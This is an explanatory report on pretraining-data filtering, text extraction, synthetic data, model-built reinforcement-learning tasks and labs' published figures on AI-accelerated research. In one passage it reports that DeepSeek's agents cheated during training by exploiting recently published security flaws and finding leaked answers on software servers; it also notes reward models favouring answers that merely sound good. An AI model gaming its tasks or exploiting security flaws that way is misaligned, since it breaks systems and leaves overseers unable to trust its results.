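FastText is one of the simplest classifiers. This version compared the words and word pairs on a page with those in about 400,000 example documents. Half were ordinary web pages, and half were good examples from a public set of instructions and answers and from popular posts on a forum where people explain things in simple terms.

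The choice of good examples made a large difference. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 with these examples, but only 35.7 with Wikipedia articles. The Olmo 3 classifier, which learned from explanations and chat conversations, follows the same idea.

Li and colleagues used the finished dataset to train a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64% on MMLU. Llama 3 8B scored 66% but used 6.6 times as much compute in training. The team came mainly from universities, research institutes and companies outside the leading labs, and released everything.

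Later comparisons of FineWeb-Edu with DataComp-LM gave mixed results. Li and colleagues found that after training on 280 billion tokens, a model scored 51% on MMLU with their DataComp-LM data and 37% with FineWeb-Edu. *SmolLM2* (2025) reports that after 350 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and DataComp-LM did better on tests of common sense. Its developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM. In Arabic, a classifier trained on a model's grades beat fastText across ten tests even though it kept less text, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). Each filter seems to improve a model most at whatever the filter selects for, which is a reason to combine them.

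### What graders get wrong

Graders' scores depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 pages from FineWeb and had a Qwen model reword them to read like Wikipedia while keeping the same information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Across the three classifiers they tested, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from failing to passing, which is a lot for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. The same rewording could be used to get propaganda into future training data.

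Some of the error comes from the model that does the original grading. Three people graded each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu rubric, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording.

An educational filter also narrows what a model learns. Penedo and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Their model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted research papers and mathematics better than the one trained on FineWeb, but did worse on forums and general web pages. Switching from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu raised perplexity from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English, and from 99 to 192 on the matching set in white-aligned English.

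A quality classifier trained on English can also help filter text in other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested models trained on text in English and 20 other languages. Using a classifier trained only on English grades gave much better data than using none, and training it on all the languages added only a slight gain. The classifier processes each page with a multilingual model, so much of what it learns about quality in English carries over.

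### When filtering leaves too little text

Strict filters are hard to use in large training runs because they leave too little text. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens, so it would have to be used more than four times to fill Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion, and about 28 times to fill the 36 trillion used for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Lowering the filter's passing score from 3 to 2 leaves 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that training compute is increasing faster than the supply of high-quality text, which makes the shortage worse.

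Repeating the best pages works only up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared models trained on the top 1% of pages by quality with models trained on the next 9%. By 30 billion tokens, the top 1% had been repeated so often that the models trained on it made worse predictions, with a loss (prediction error) of 2.80, against 2.33 for those trained on the next 9%.

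The best strictness therefore depends on the size of the run. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a dataset. The strictest filter won with little compute, and lighter ones overtook it as compute increased. A formula fits the results:

percentage of tokens to keep = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The share of tokens to keep doubles each time compute rises 16-fold. A run of 10²¹ operations should keep about 7% of the tokens, and one of 10²³ about 22%. Llama 3's largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, for which the formula gives 99%, or almost no filtering. That is a large extrapolation, and Nvidia had already cleaned the dataset.

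In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models for many passes on a 670-million-token sample of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample when trained long enough. Larger models also improved when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

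The filters will stay useful for some time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM pool, without filtering, could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ operations, roughly 26,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.

If these results hold at full scale, strict filters help developers with small budgets more than they help leading labs. A developer with a small budget needs only a little text, so it can take the best of what others have published. A leading lab needs so much text that it may gain more from finding and repairing good text than from throwing bad text away.

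### Extracting more text from PDFs and web pages

PDFs contain a lot of good writing, including textbooks and research papers, but columns, tables and equations make it hard to extract. Qwen's developers trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images, to recognise the text in PDFs, then used Qwen2.5 to clean up the result. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this added trillions of tokens to the training data. The developers also labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, subject and safety. They used these labels and tests on small models to choose the training mix by document instead of by source. The team did not publish how much each step improved Qwen3.

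Extracting text from PDFs requires a model to read every page, so sampling cannot cut the cost, but using a small specialised model can. The Allen Institute for AI, whose Olmo 3 was also trained on academic PDFs, built *olmOCR* (2025) by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 260,000 pages. It converts a million pages for less than $190, one thirty-second of the price with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. At 1,000 tokens a page, a trillion tokens would cost about $190,000 with olmOCR and $6 million with GPT-4o. Anyone can download olmOCR, so a lab that owns a stronger model has little advantage at this task.

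Rule-based tools already extract text from web pages well. Li and colleagues raised their score from 20.7 to 24.5 just by replacing Common Crawl's own text with the output of Trafilatura, a free rule-based tool. On one test in *AICC* (2025), a model called MinerU-HTML scored 0.82 for recovering the main text, compared with 0.64 for Trafilatura, and it did especially well on tables and forum discussions. But *WCXB* (2026) found a much smaller gap on its own set of pages, with 0.83 for MinerU-HTML and 0.79 for Trafilatura, and a newer rule-based tool scored higher than both, at 0.86.

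Better text extraction slightly improves the trained model. *Dripper* (2025) compared training on text extracted by a small language model with training on text extracted by Trafilatura. Average accuracy on 13 benchmarks was 50.8% with the language model's text and 49.7% with Trafilatura's.

Developers have also begun to use models to edit pages instead of only accepting or rejecting them. Three systems from 2026 take different approaches:

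- *ReScraper* (2026) trains one model to extract and clean a page by writing short lists of edits, which an ordinary program then carries out. The model learned from a stronger teacher's edits and removes about as many lines per page as the teacher does. On the test pages it kept, its text was typically a quarter shorter than that of a standard tool.
- *UltraX* (2026) only deletes material such as adverts and menus, and leaves the remaining text exactly as it was. A model looks at 15 samples from each dataset, notes the common kinds of clutter and adjusts the cleaning instructions to match.
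- *DataOrchestra* (2026) splits documents into passages of up to 1,024 tokens and chooses to drop, keep or clean each one. Cleaning can mean deleting a few lines or repairing a broken table.

A list of edits is much shorter than a whole page, so generating one takes less compute. Deletions also cannot introduce false statements. Some developers go further and have models rewrite the text.

### Agents that design the filter

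In all these cases, people still decide how the pipeline works. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to agents running on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent had to pick 2.6% of ClimbMix, a public Nvidia dataset of 400 billion tokens. The agent wrote code to choose the documents. The system then trained four copies of a tiny model on a sample of them and returned the average result, and the agent revised its code.

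Each step of the search needed four training runs of about ten minutes each on one chip, so 200 steps used about 133 chip-hours, or less than $300 at $2 an hour. The best programs picked a third to a half of the documents at random to keep the original data's variety. They chose the rest by length, repetition and how easily a small model could predict the text, with some randomness added.

The researchers then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on the selected text. The table gives the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter models, averaged over three runs. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better.

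| Selection method | Average task score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 26.1 | 0.7055 |
| DataComp-LM classifier | 24.7 | 0.7499 |
| Filter by predictability | 25.4 | 0.7267 |
| Tuned mix of topics | 25.7 | 0.7124 |
| Agent's program, tuned for task score | 27.3 | 0.7064 |
| Agent's program, tuned for bits per byte | 26.5 | 0.7065 |

The agents' programs beat every human-designed method, but so did picking documents at random. Nvidia had already filtered ClimbMix heavily, which left little for a second filter to remove. The best program's task score was 1.2 points higher than random selection's, but it varied by about 1.3 points from run to run. Random selection was slightly better on bits per byte.

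A much larger gain came from ClimbMix itself. In a public contest to train a small model quickly, replacing FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix cut training time by about 27%, a speedup of nearly 1.4x, according to Meng and colleagues. Anyone can get this gain by downloading the dataset.

*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) tested agents on choosing examples to teach a model about images. The agents matched strong published methods within ten attempts, but mostly by adjusting settings. When the researchers made them base each attempt on a published method, one agent produced a filter that beat the same strong methods with a tenth of the data. Prime Intellect's agents also relied on known ideas.

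An agent that works towards a single benchmark may also find data that helps with that benchmark and little else. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tries to prevent this by having agents improve a model in several subjects at once and then testing it on other benchmarks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

None of these accounts of quality filtering comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Penedo and colleagues say that many companies treat how they select pretraining data as a closely guarded trade secret. Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, told Fortune (2025) that the big labs are "incredibly secretive" about it, partly because of competition and partly because of copyright.

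Labs are a little more open about removing dangerous material. OpenAI has said that it reused an existing filter to remove hazardous biological knowledge from the training data for its open-weight model. Anthropic has published the results of an experiment. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what was left.

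On a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by about a third. Scores on general knowledge, science and code did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues do not give the models' sizes or say whether Anthropic trained any released version of Claude this way.

A later paper from Anthropic and Stanford, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), found that removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate the two.

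A developer does not need a leading model for this kind of filtering. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter that first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms. This step takes almost no computation and clears about 90% of documents. A small classifier, trained partly on text from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B, checks the rest.

### Whether a stronger grader gives better data

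Anthropic's experiment is one of the few direct tests of this question. Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the company's strongest models, with a much smaller model they had trained to flag harmful documents. On documents written for the test, Sonnet's F1 score was 0.96 and the small model's was 0.94. (F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that are flagged.) Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it as a second check on documents the small model had flagged.

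Models trained on text filtered with the double check scored slightly higher on the weapons test than models trained on unfiltered text, the opposite of the intended effect. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the score. Chen and colleagues suggest the double check failed because real web pages differ from the test documents and because harm is hard to define in a prompt. The small model had an advantage because it learned from labelled examples.

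Quality filtering offers similar hints. The three classifiers that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested had each learned from a different grader, and they gave the same 100,000 pages average scores of 1.17, 1.18 and 1.19, though they may still have disagreed about individual pages. In AutoData, the agents could use notes from Gemini 3 Flash on factual errors and faulty reasoning in some of the documents, but neither of the two winning programs used them.

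However, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B graded German pages better on average than two models less than half its size. So a model can be too weak to grade pages well, at least outside English.

The small classifier limits how much a better grader can help. FineWeb-Edu's classifier can read only 512 tokens of a page, and it identified pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher with an F1 score of 82%. If a stronger model detected a subtle error halfway through a long article, the classifier would probably not learn to detect errors like it. A leading lab could pay for a larger classifier, or have a strong model grade every page in a small, valuable part of the corpus, where $1 per million tokens is affordable.

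Most of these graders date from 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A 2026 model might judge qualities that Llama 3 could not, such as whether an argument is sound. To find out whether that matters, someone would have to train models on data chosen by old and new graders, with everything else the same.

Such tests cost far more than the grading. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models to develop their datasets, using about 80,000 chip-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. Labs that are behind can reduce this cost by testing on small models. Li and colleagues found that ten datasets ranked in almost the same order when tested on models with 2.8 billion parameters as on models with 7 billion. Models with 400 million parameters gave a rougher but still useful ranking. But small tests don't reliably show how strict a filter should be in a very large run, since the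 best setting changes with compute. Only labs that train the largest models can check the best setting for such runs directly, and they don't have to publish what they find.

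## Rewriting and generating training data with models

Strict filters leave too little text for the largest training runs, and repeating the same pages helps only up to a point. Developers therefore also use models to generate more data. A model can rewrite a good page in several forms, so that the next model is trained on the same facts in different words. Models can also write reinforcement learning tasks and the programs that check the answers.

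### Rewriting instead of repeating

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI compared rewriting training text with repeating it in *Kimi K2* (2025). The team trained an early version of the model on encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes through it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
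| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

A single rewrite brought 70% of the total gain. Clearer wording may therefore have helped more than variety did.

Moonshot prompts a model to rewrite text in different styles and from different points of view. The model rewrites long documents in short pieces, because it would lose information if it rewrote them whole. A separate check compares the meaning of each new passage with that of the original, but Moonshot does not report how many passages fail. It rewrote its other large collections of factual text at most twice, and it lists invented facts among the problems it has not solved.

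Nvidia used rewriting on a much larger scale. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a 12-billion-parameter model wrote 1.9 trillion. The model rewrote low-quality pages as clean, encyclopedia-style prose and turned high-quality pages into questions and answers, summaries and lists of facts.

The team tested the two uses separately, training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. Rewriting the poor pages raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting model introduced some false statements, but they did not check its output against the originals. For the good pages, they started with a mix that repeated each page eight times. Replacing four of the repeats with rewritten versions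 raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

Other teams report much larger gains. *BeyondWeb* (2025) comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of lightly filtered web text, a 7.7x speedup. The speedup over Nvidia's rewritten text was 2.7x. Neither figure includes the computing used to write the data. DatologyAI also rewrote pages from a better source than the baseline's web text, so some of the 7.7x comes from choosing good pages.

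In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study led by Meta, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training only on web text. The web text was unfiltered, so it was an easy baseline to beat. The filter used to build FineWeb-Edu, for example, gave a speedup of nearly 8x on one exam without any rewriting.

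### How large the rewriting model has to be

Su and colleagues hoped for a "flywheel" in which better data produces better models, which then write better data. This feedback could widen a lab's lead, but it requires stronger models to be better at rewriting. Several teams have tested whether they are.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues at Hugging Face ran the most thorough test in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). They used five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to turn web pages into maths problems with worked solutions, then trained new models on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. DatologyAI ran a similar test with three sizes of Llama. The two teams used different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

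| Size of rewriting model | DatologyAI, 1B model trained | Niklaus and colleagues, 1.2B model trained | Niklaus and colleagues, 6.2B model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1 billion | 47.3 | 15.31 | 16.85 |
| 3 or 4 billion | 48.8 | 15.06 | 16.69 |
| 8 billion | 49.2 | | |
| 12 billion | | 14.68 | 17.06 |
| 27 billion | | 14.76 | 16.69 |

DatologyAI found a small gain from writing training data with models larger than 3 billion parameters, while Niklaus and colleagues found no consistent gain beyond 1 billion. Repeating a run with a different random start changed Niklaus and colleagues' scores by up to about half a point, so many of the differences between the larger models could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues found that models larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better data.

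A model's general ability was also a poor predictor of how useful its rewritten data would be. DatologyAI compared four rewriting models from different developers. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest benchmark score but wrote the most useful data, although the results for all four were within a point of one another.

The instructions given to the rewriting model affected scores more than the model's size did. With the same 1-billion-parameter rewriter, text rewritten as maths problems scored 15.31, while text rewritten as encyclopedia-style prose scored 13.14. The second score was lower than the 13.77 for DataComp-LM, the filtered web dataset, without any rewriting.

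Variety mattered as well. Niklaus and colleagues compared two models of the same size, SmolLM2 and Qwen 3, on the maths prompt. In a sample of 1,000, all of Qwen's outputs had a complete problem and solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's did. Models trained on SmolLM2's data still performed better. Qwen's outputs followed a template, and in a larger sample about three-quarters of them began with the same word.

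Some of these gains may come from teaching models the format of the tests. Rewriting pages as tables with a question attached raised the score on one reading test by almost 19 points, while scores on common-sense tests fell slightly. Rewriting may also need a stronger model when the instructions are harder. When the prompt asked for reasoning and planning before the rewrite, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one (14.58 against 13.72).

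Rewriting data is cheap with a small model. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to write 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 chip-hours, which would cost $29,400 at $2 an hour. Producing the 400 billion tokens of an earlier dataset, REWIRE, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 took about 352,000 chip-hours, which would cost $704,000 at the same rate. The smaller model's dataset also gave better results.

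Developers with strong models of their own have drawn the same conclusion. Nvidia used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for all the rewriting of web data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It rewrote the second-best tier of pages as well as the best, which added 2.1 trillion tokens. The Korean company SK Telecom used both its own models and stronger open ones to write new data for the model in its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

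The models trained in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and the rewriting models were far weaker than the best of 2026. A leading lab might get more from using a strong rewriter on difficult technical material, but no published experiment has shown this.

### Writing a whole corpus from a few articles

When a model rewrites a page, it takes the facts from that page. It has to supply more itself when it writes new material, so how capable it is should matter more. *It's All Training* (2026), led by the start-up Pleias, uses a method between the two. The researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents into SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers.

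A leading model wrote only the initial examples. Smaller models trained on those examples then wrote the full dataset. The model that wrote the queries, for instance, was a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma. About a fifth of the dataset's questions can't be answered confidently, so a model trained on it learns to correct false premises or admit doubt. Hugging Face divided the work between large and small models in the same way for FineWeb-Edu.

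A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs, even after those two had extra training in answering questions. The SYNTH model did poorly on tests of broad web knowledge. Niklaus and colleagues, using different tests, got a score of 10.03 from SYNTH and 13.77 from DataComp-LM. A dataset written as questions and answers may look best on tests that reward skill at answering questions.

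### Tasks for reinforcement learning

To train an agent with reinforcement learning, a developer needs environments as well as tasks, meaning the files, data and tools that the agent works with. People used to build most of these by hand. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a model build them, in a process with four steps:

1. An agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip. It collects relevant data from the internet and stores it in a database.
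2. It writes tools for looking things up in the database, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city.
3. It writes a simple task, a solution and a program that checks solutions. The solution may get its data only through the tools. If it fails the check, the agent revises the solution or the checker.
4. It makes the task harder step by step, updating the solution and the checker and adding tools where necessary.

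One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and a food budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan takes a long search to find but is easy to check.

DeepSeek then had its model attempt each task 100 times and discarded any task it never solved. Some of those tasks were probably impossible, and the rest were too hard to be useful. When every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, so the model cannot learn which was better. The process left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments, a small part of the total.

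| Type of task | Number | Environment | Source of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Using code to solve problems | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| General tasks such as trip planning | 4,417 | Built by a model | Written by models |

For software tasks, a DeepSeek agent took a reported bug and its known fix from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and set up the program to run. DeepSeek kept the task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. For search tasks, one agent wrote a question and answer about an obscure subject, and several others tried to answer the question. DeepSeek kept it only if the original answer was right and all the other agents' answers were wrong.

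A stronger model can make use of harder tasks. If it solves a task on a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that the task survives DeepSeek's filter is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^100

Suppose a model attempts each task 100 times, and a task is kept for training only if at least one attempt succeeds. A task that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts then has about a 10% chance of being kept. If a better model solves it once in 100, the chance rises to 63%. Each generation of models can therefore train on tasks that the previous one rarely solved. This feedback is more direct than any found in the rewriting experiments.

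By September 2026, DeepSeek had divided the work among more agents. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), one agent designs a coding task and another builds the environment, tests it and removes any traces of the answer. Several agents then attempt the task. An inspector agent reads the attempts and looks for errors, unclear instructions and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. DeepSeek also trains its model to write better tasks by rewarding it for ones that are both difficult and correct.

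Cheating is still a problem, as it is with kernels. During training, DeepSeek's agents exploited recently published security flaws and found leaked answers on servers that distribute software.

DeepSeek used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to better data and environments. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% and V4-Flash scored 54.4%. But V4.1-Flash also has a new design, more parameters and better pretraining data, so the difference of about 20 points doesn't measure the effect of the post-training data and environments alone.

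### Feedback from a model

A program can't check the answers to many requests, such as a request to explain a diagnosis kindly, but developers can have a model judge them against written principles. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model first criticised its own answers against a principle, such as avoiding harm, and rewrote them. The team then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model read pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The team used those choices to train a second model to score answers, and used its scores as the rewards for reinforcement learning.

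The written principles serve the same purpose as the checking program in DeepSeek's trip-planning task, but less reliably. A program applies the same test every time, whereas a model can prefer an answer that merely sounds good, and training will then produce more such answers.

Newer systems use more specific criteria. For some search tasks without a single right answer, DeepSeek-V3.2's developers wrote detailed scoring guides (rubrics) and had a model grade answers against them. Kimi K2 learned partly from grading its own answers against rubrics. A lab with a better grading model should get better rewards, though the published reports do not measure how much better.

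### Whether model-written data makes models worse

The best-known objection to training models on generated text is model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small, 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia articles and used it to generate a new dataset. They then trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The later models became worse at predicting real text, and some produced repetitive nonsense. Rare facts and phrasings tend to disappear first, because each model generates them less often than they appear in its training data.

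In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on 10% of the original articles. The decline was then much smaller.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pursued this point in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They trained small models on children's stories over several generations. In one arm, each generation's stories replaced the previous data, and prediction error rose. In the other, the new stories joined a growing pile that included the originals, and error did not rise. For a simple linear model, it is possible to calculate the error after n generations exactly, where e is the error of the first:

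- replacing the data: n × e
- adding to the data: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten generations, the error is 10e in the first case and about 1.55e in the second, where it can never exceed about 1.64e. Adding new data to the old also gives later models more data to train on, which accounts for part of the difference.

Filtering model-generated data also helps. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng and colleagues had models solve matrix problems and summarise news articles, then trained new models on the results. Training on all the outputs made the new models worse. Discarding bad outputs first prevented this, even when the checker made mistakes. DeepSeek's tests and Moonshot's comparison of meanings are also meant to remove bad outputs.

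In large-scale pretraining tests, the results depend on the kind of text. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten web pages, but they did with textbooks that a model had written from little more than a topic. A mix that was two-thirds textbooks did worse than plain web text, while a mix that was one-third textbooks eventually did better. Niklaus and colleagues also got better results when they mixed original pages with the rewritten text. For tutorials, this raised the score from 12.32 to 14.30. Both teams tested only one generation of training on model-written text, whereas a lab that trains every model on its predecessor's writing goes through many.

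DeepSeek has been cautious about training on text written by models. It trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on web pages and e-books without adding synthetic data, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For V4.1-Flash, it removed text by weaker models and poor machine translations from its pretraining data, on the grounds that such text mostly repeats what other pages contain. The web now holds a lot of this text, so every developer has to filter out some of it, even one that generates no synthetic data.

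### What leading labs have that followers lack

A leading lab's stronger model seems to bring little advantage in rewriting training data. Good small models are free, as are Nvidia's and Hugging Face's finished datasets. Leading labs may even gain less than others, because they train the largest models. Kang and colleagues projected from their results that synthetic text would become less useful as models grow.

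A stronger model should help more with writing and checking tasks, because one subtle mistake in a checker can spoil the reward. Even so, followers have done well with their own models and methods. *QUEST* (2026), from Ohio State University, describes how to train research agents entirely on synthetic tasks. Its 35-billion-parameter agent comes close to closed agents on eight benchmarks and beats some of them. V4.1-Flash slightly outscored Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE, by 74.2% to 74.0%. But on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes scientific work that needs expert knowledge, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. Part of the reason may be that expert tasks are also the hardest for a weaker model to write and check.

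Records of real use are harder to copy. For V3.2, DeepSeek took its search and coding tasks from the internet or had models write them, and used no real conversations. For V4.1-Flash, it asked employees and outside partners to use the model in their daily work and volunteer records of that use. It built imitations of the software they used, recreated the situations in which the model had failed, and trained on those. A lab with many more users sees more kinds of failure and can use them as far as its privacy terms allow. DeepSeek's approach gives a lab that is behind some of the same benefit, but only for the kinds of work its staff and partners do.

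Scale also favours the leading labs. Testing each of DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks 100 times would cost about $44,000, assuming 10 cents an attempt. Many developers could afford that, but training on the tasks costs far more. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent over 10% as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and for V4.1-Flash it needed to run millions of separate environments at once.

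## What Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own research speed

A faster kernel or a cleaner dataset improves one job, but whether such gains speed up progress overall depends on the whole organisation, including the people who choose experiments, check results and divide up the chips. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how their models have changed this work. Most of these figures measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running agents, which can grow much faster than progress.

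### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share was a few percent before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The true share may be higher than reported, because the company cannot trace every line Claude wrote, and ordinary programs rather than people generated some of the rest.

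The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service that connects customers' programs to Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would be unlikely to have paid someone to spend that long on the fixes, so it gained a more reliable service but did not save four years of work.

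Anthropic also polled its research teams in March 2026, and 130 people estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

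The task stays the same, so the test is a fair way to compare successive models. But the speedup depends heavily on the starting code, which ran at less than 2% of the speed Mythos Preview reached. Code for a large training run has much less room for improvement. The Olmo 3 team reached 41% of peak speed, so even perfect code for the same calculations would have made training at most 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real training speedup.

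Anthropic also tested how well Claude decides what to try next on open-ended research problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models were given the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It favored Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

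The test favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do in ordinary work, where f is the share of moments when the researcher is about to go wrong:

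share of moments when the model's step is better = 0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

If researchers go wrong one time in ten, the model's suggestion is better about 24% of the time. The model would be right more often than the researcher only if the researcher went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments. A model like this can be useful for a second opinion if someone can tell which of its suggestions are good.

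Agents do better when a project has a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to have a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

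### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents used by its research staff were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

This figure measures how long agents work, not what they produce. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, counting agents started by other agents and the many that run at once. An hour spent on a dead end adds as much to the total as an hour spent solving the problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, therefore overstates the figure by calling it more than three days of research output for every day that people work.

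The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, respectively. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices its customers pay, and running the models presumably costs the company less. A follower that rents the same models has to pay full price, so it may not be able to afford to use them as heavily.

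OpenAI is also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Codex use rose over the same period, but so did OpenAI's computing capacity, which grew significantly, and more chips allow more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure how much OpenAI learned from each experiment.

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. They now write more of it and do much more technical support and monitoring of runs. High-level planning still makes up very little of what they write. This share may understate their role in planning, because a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

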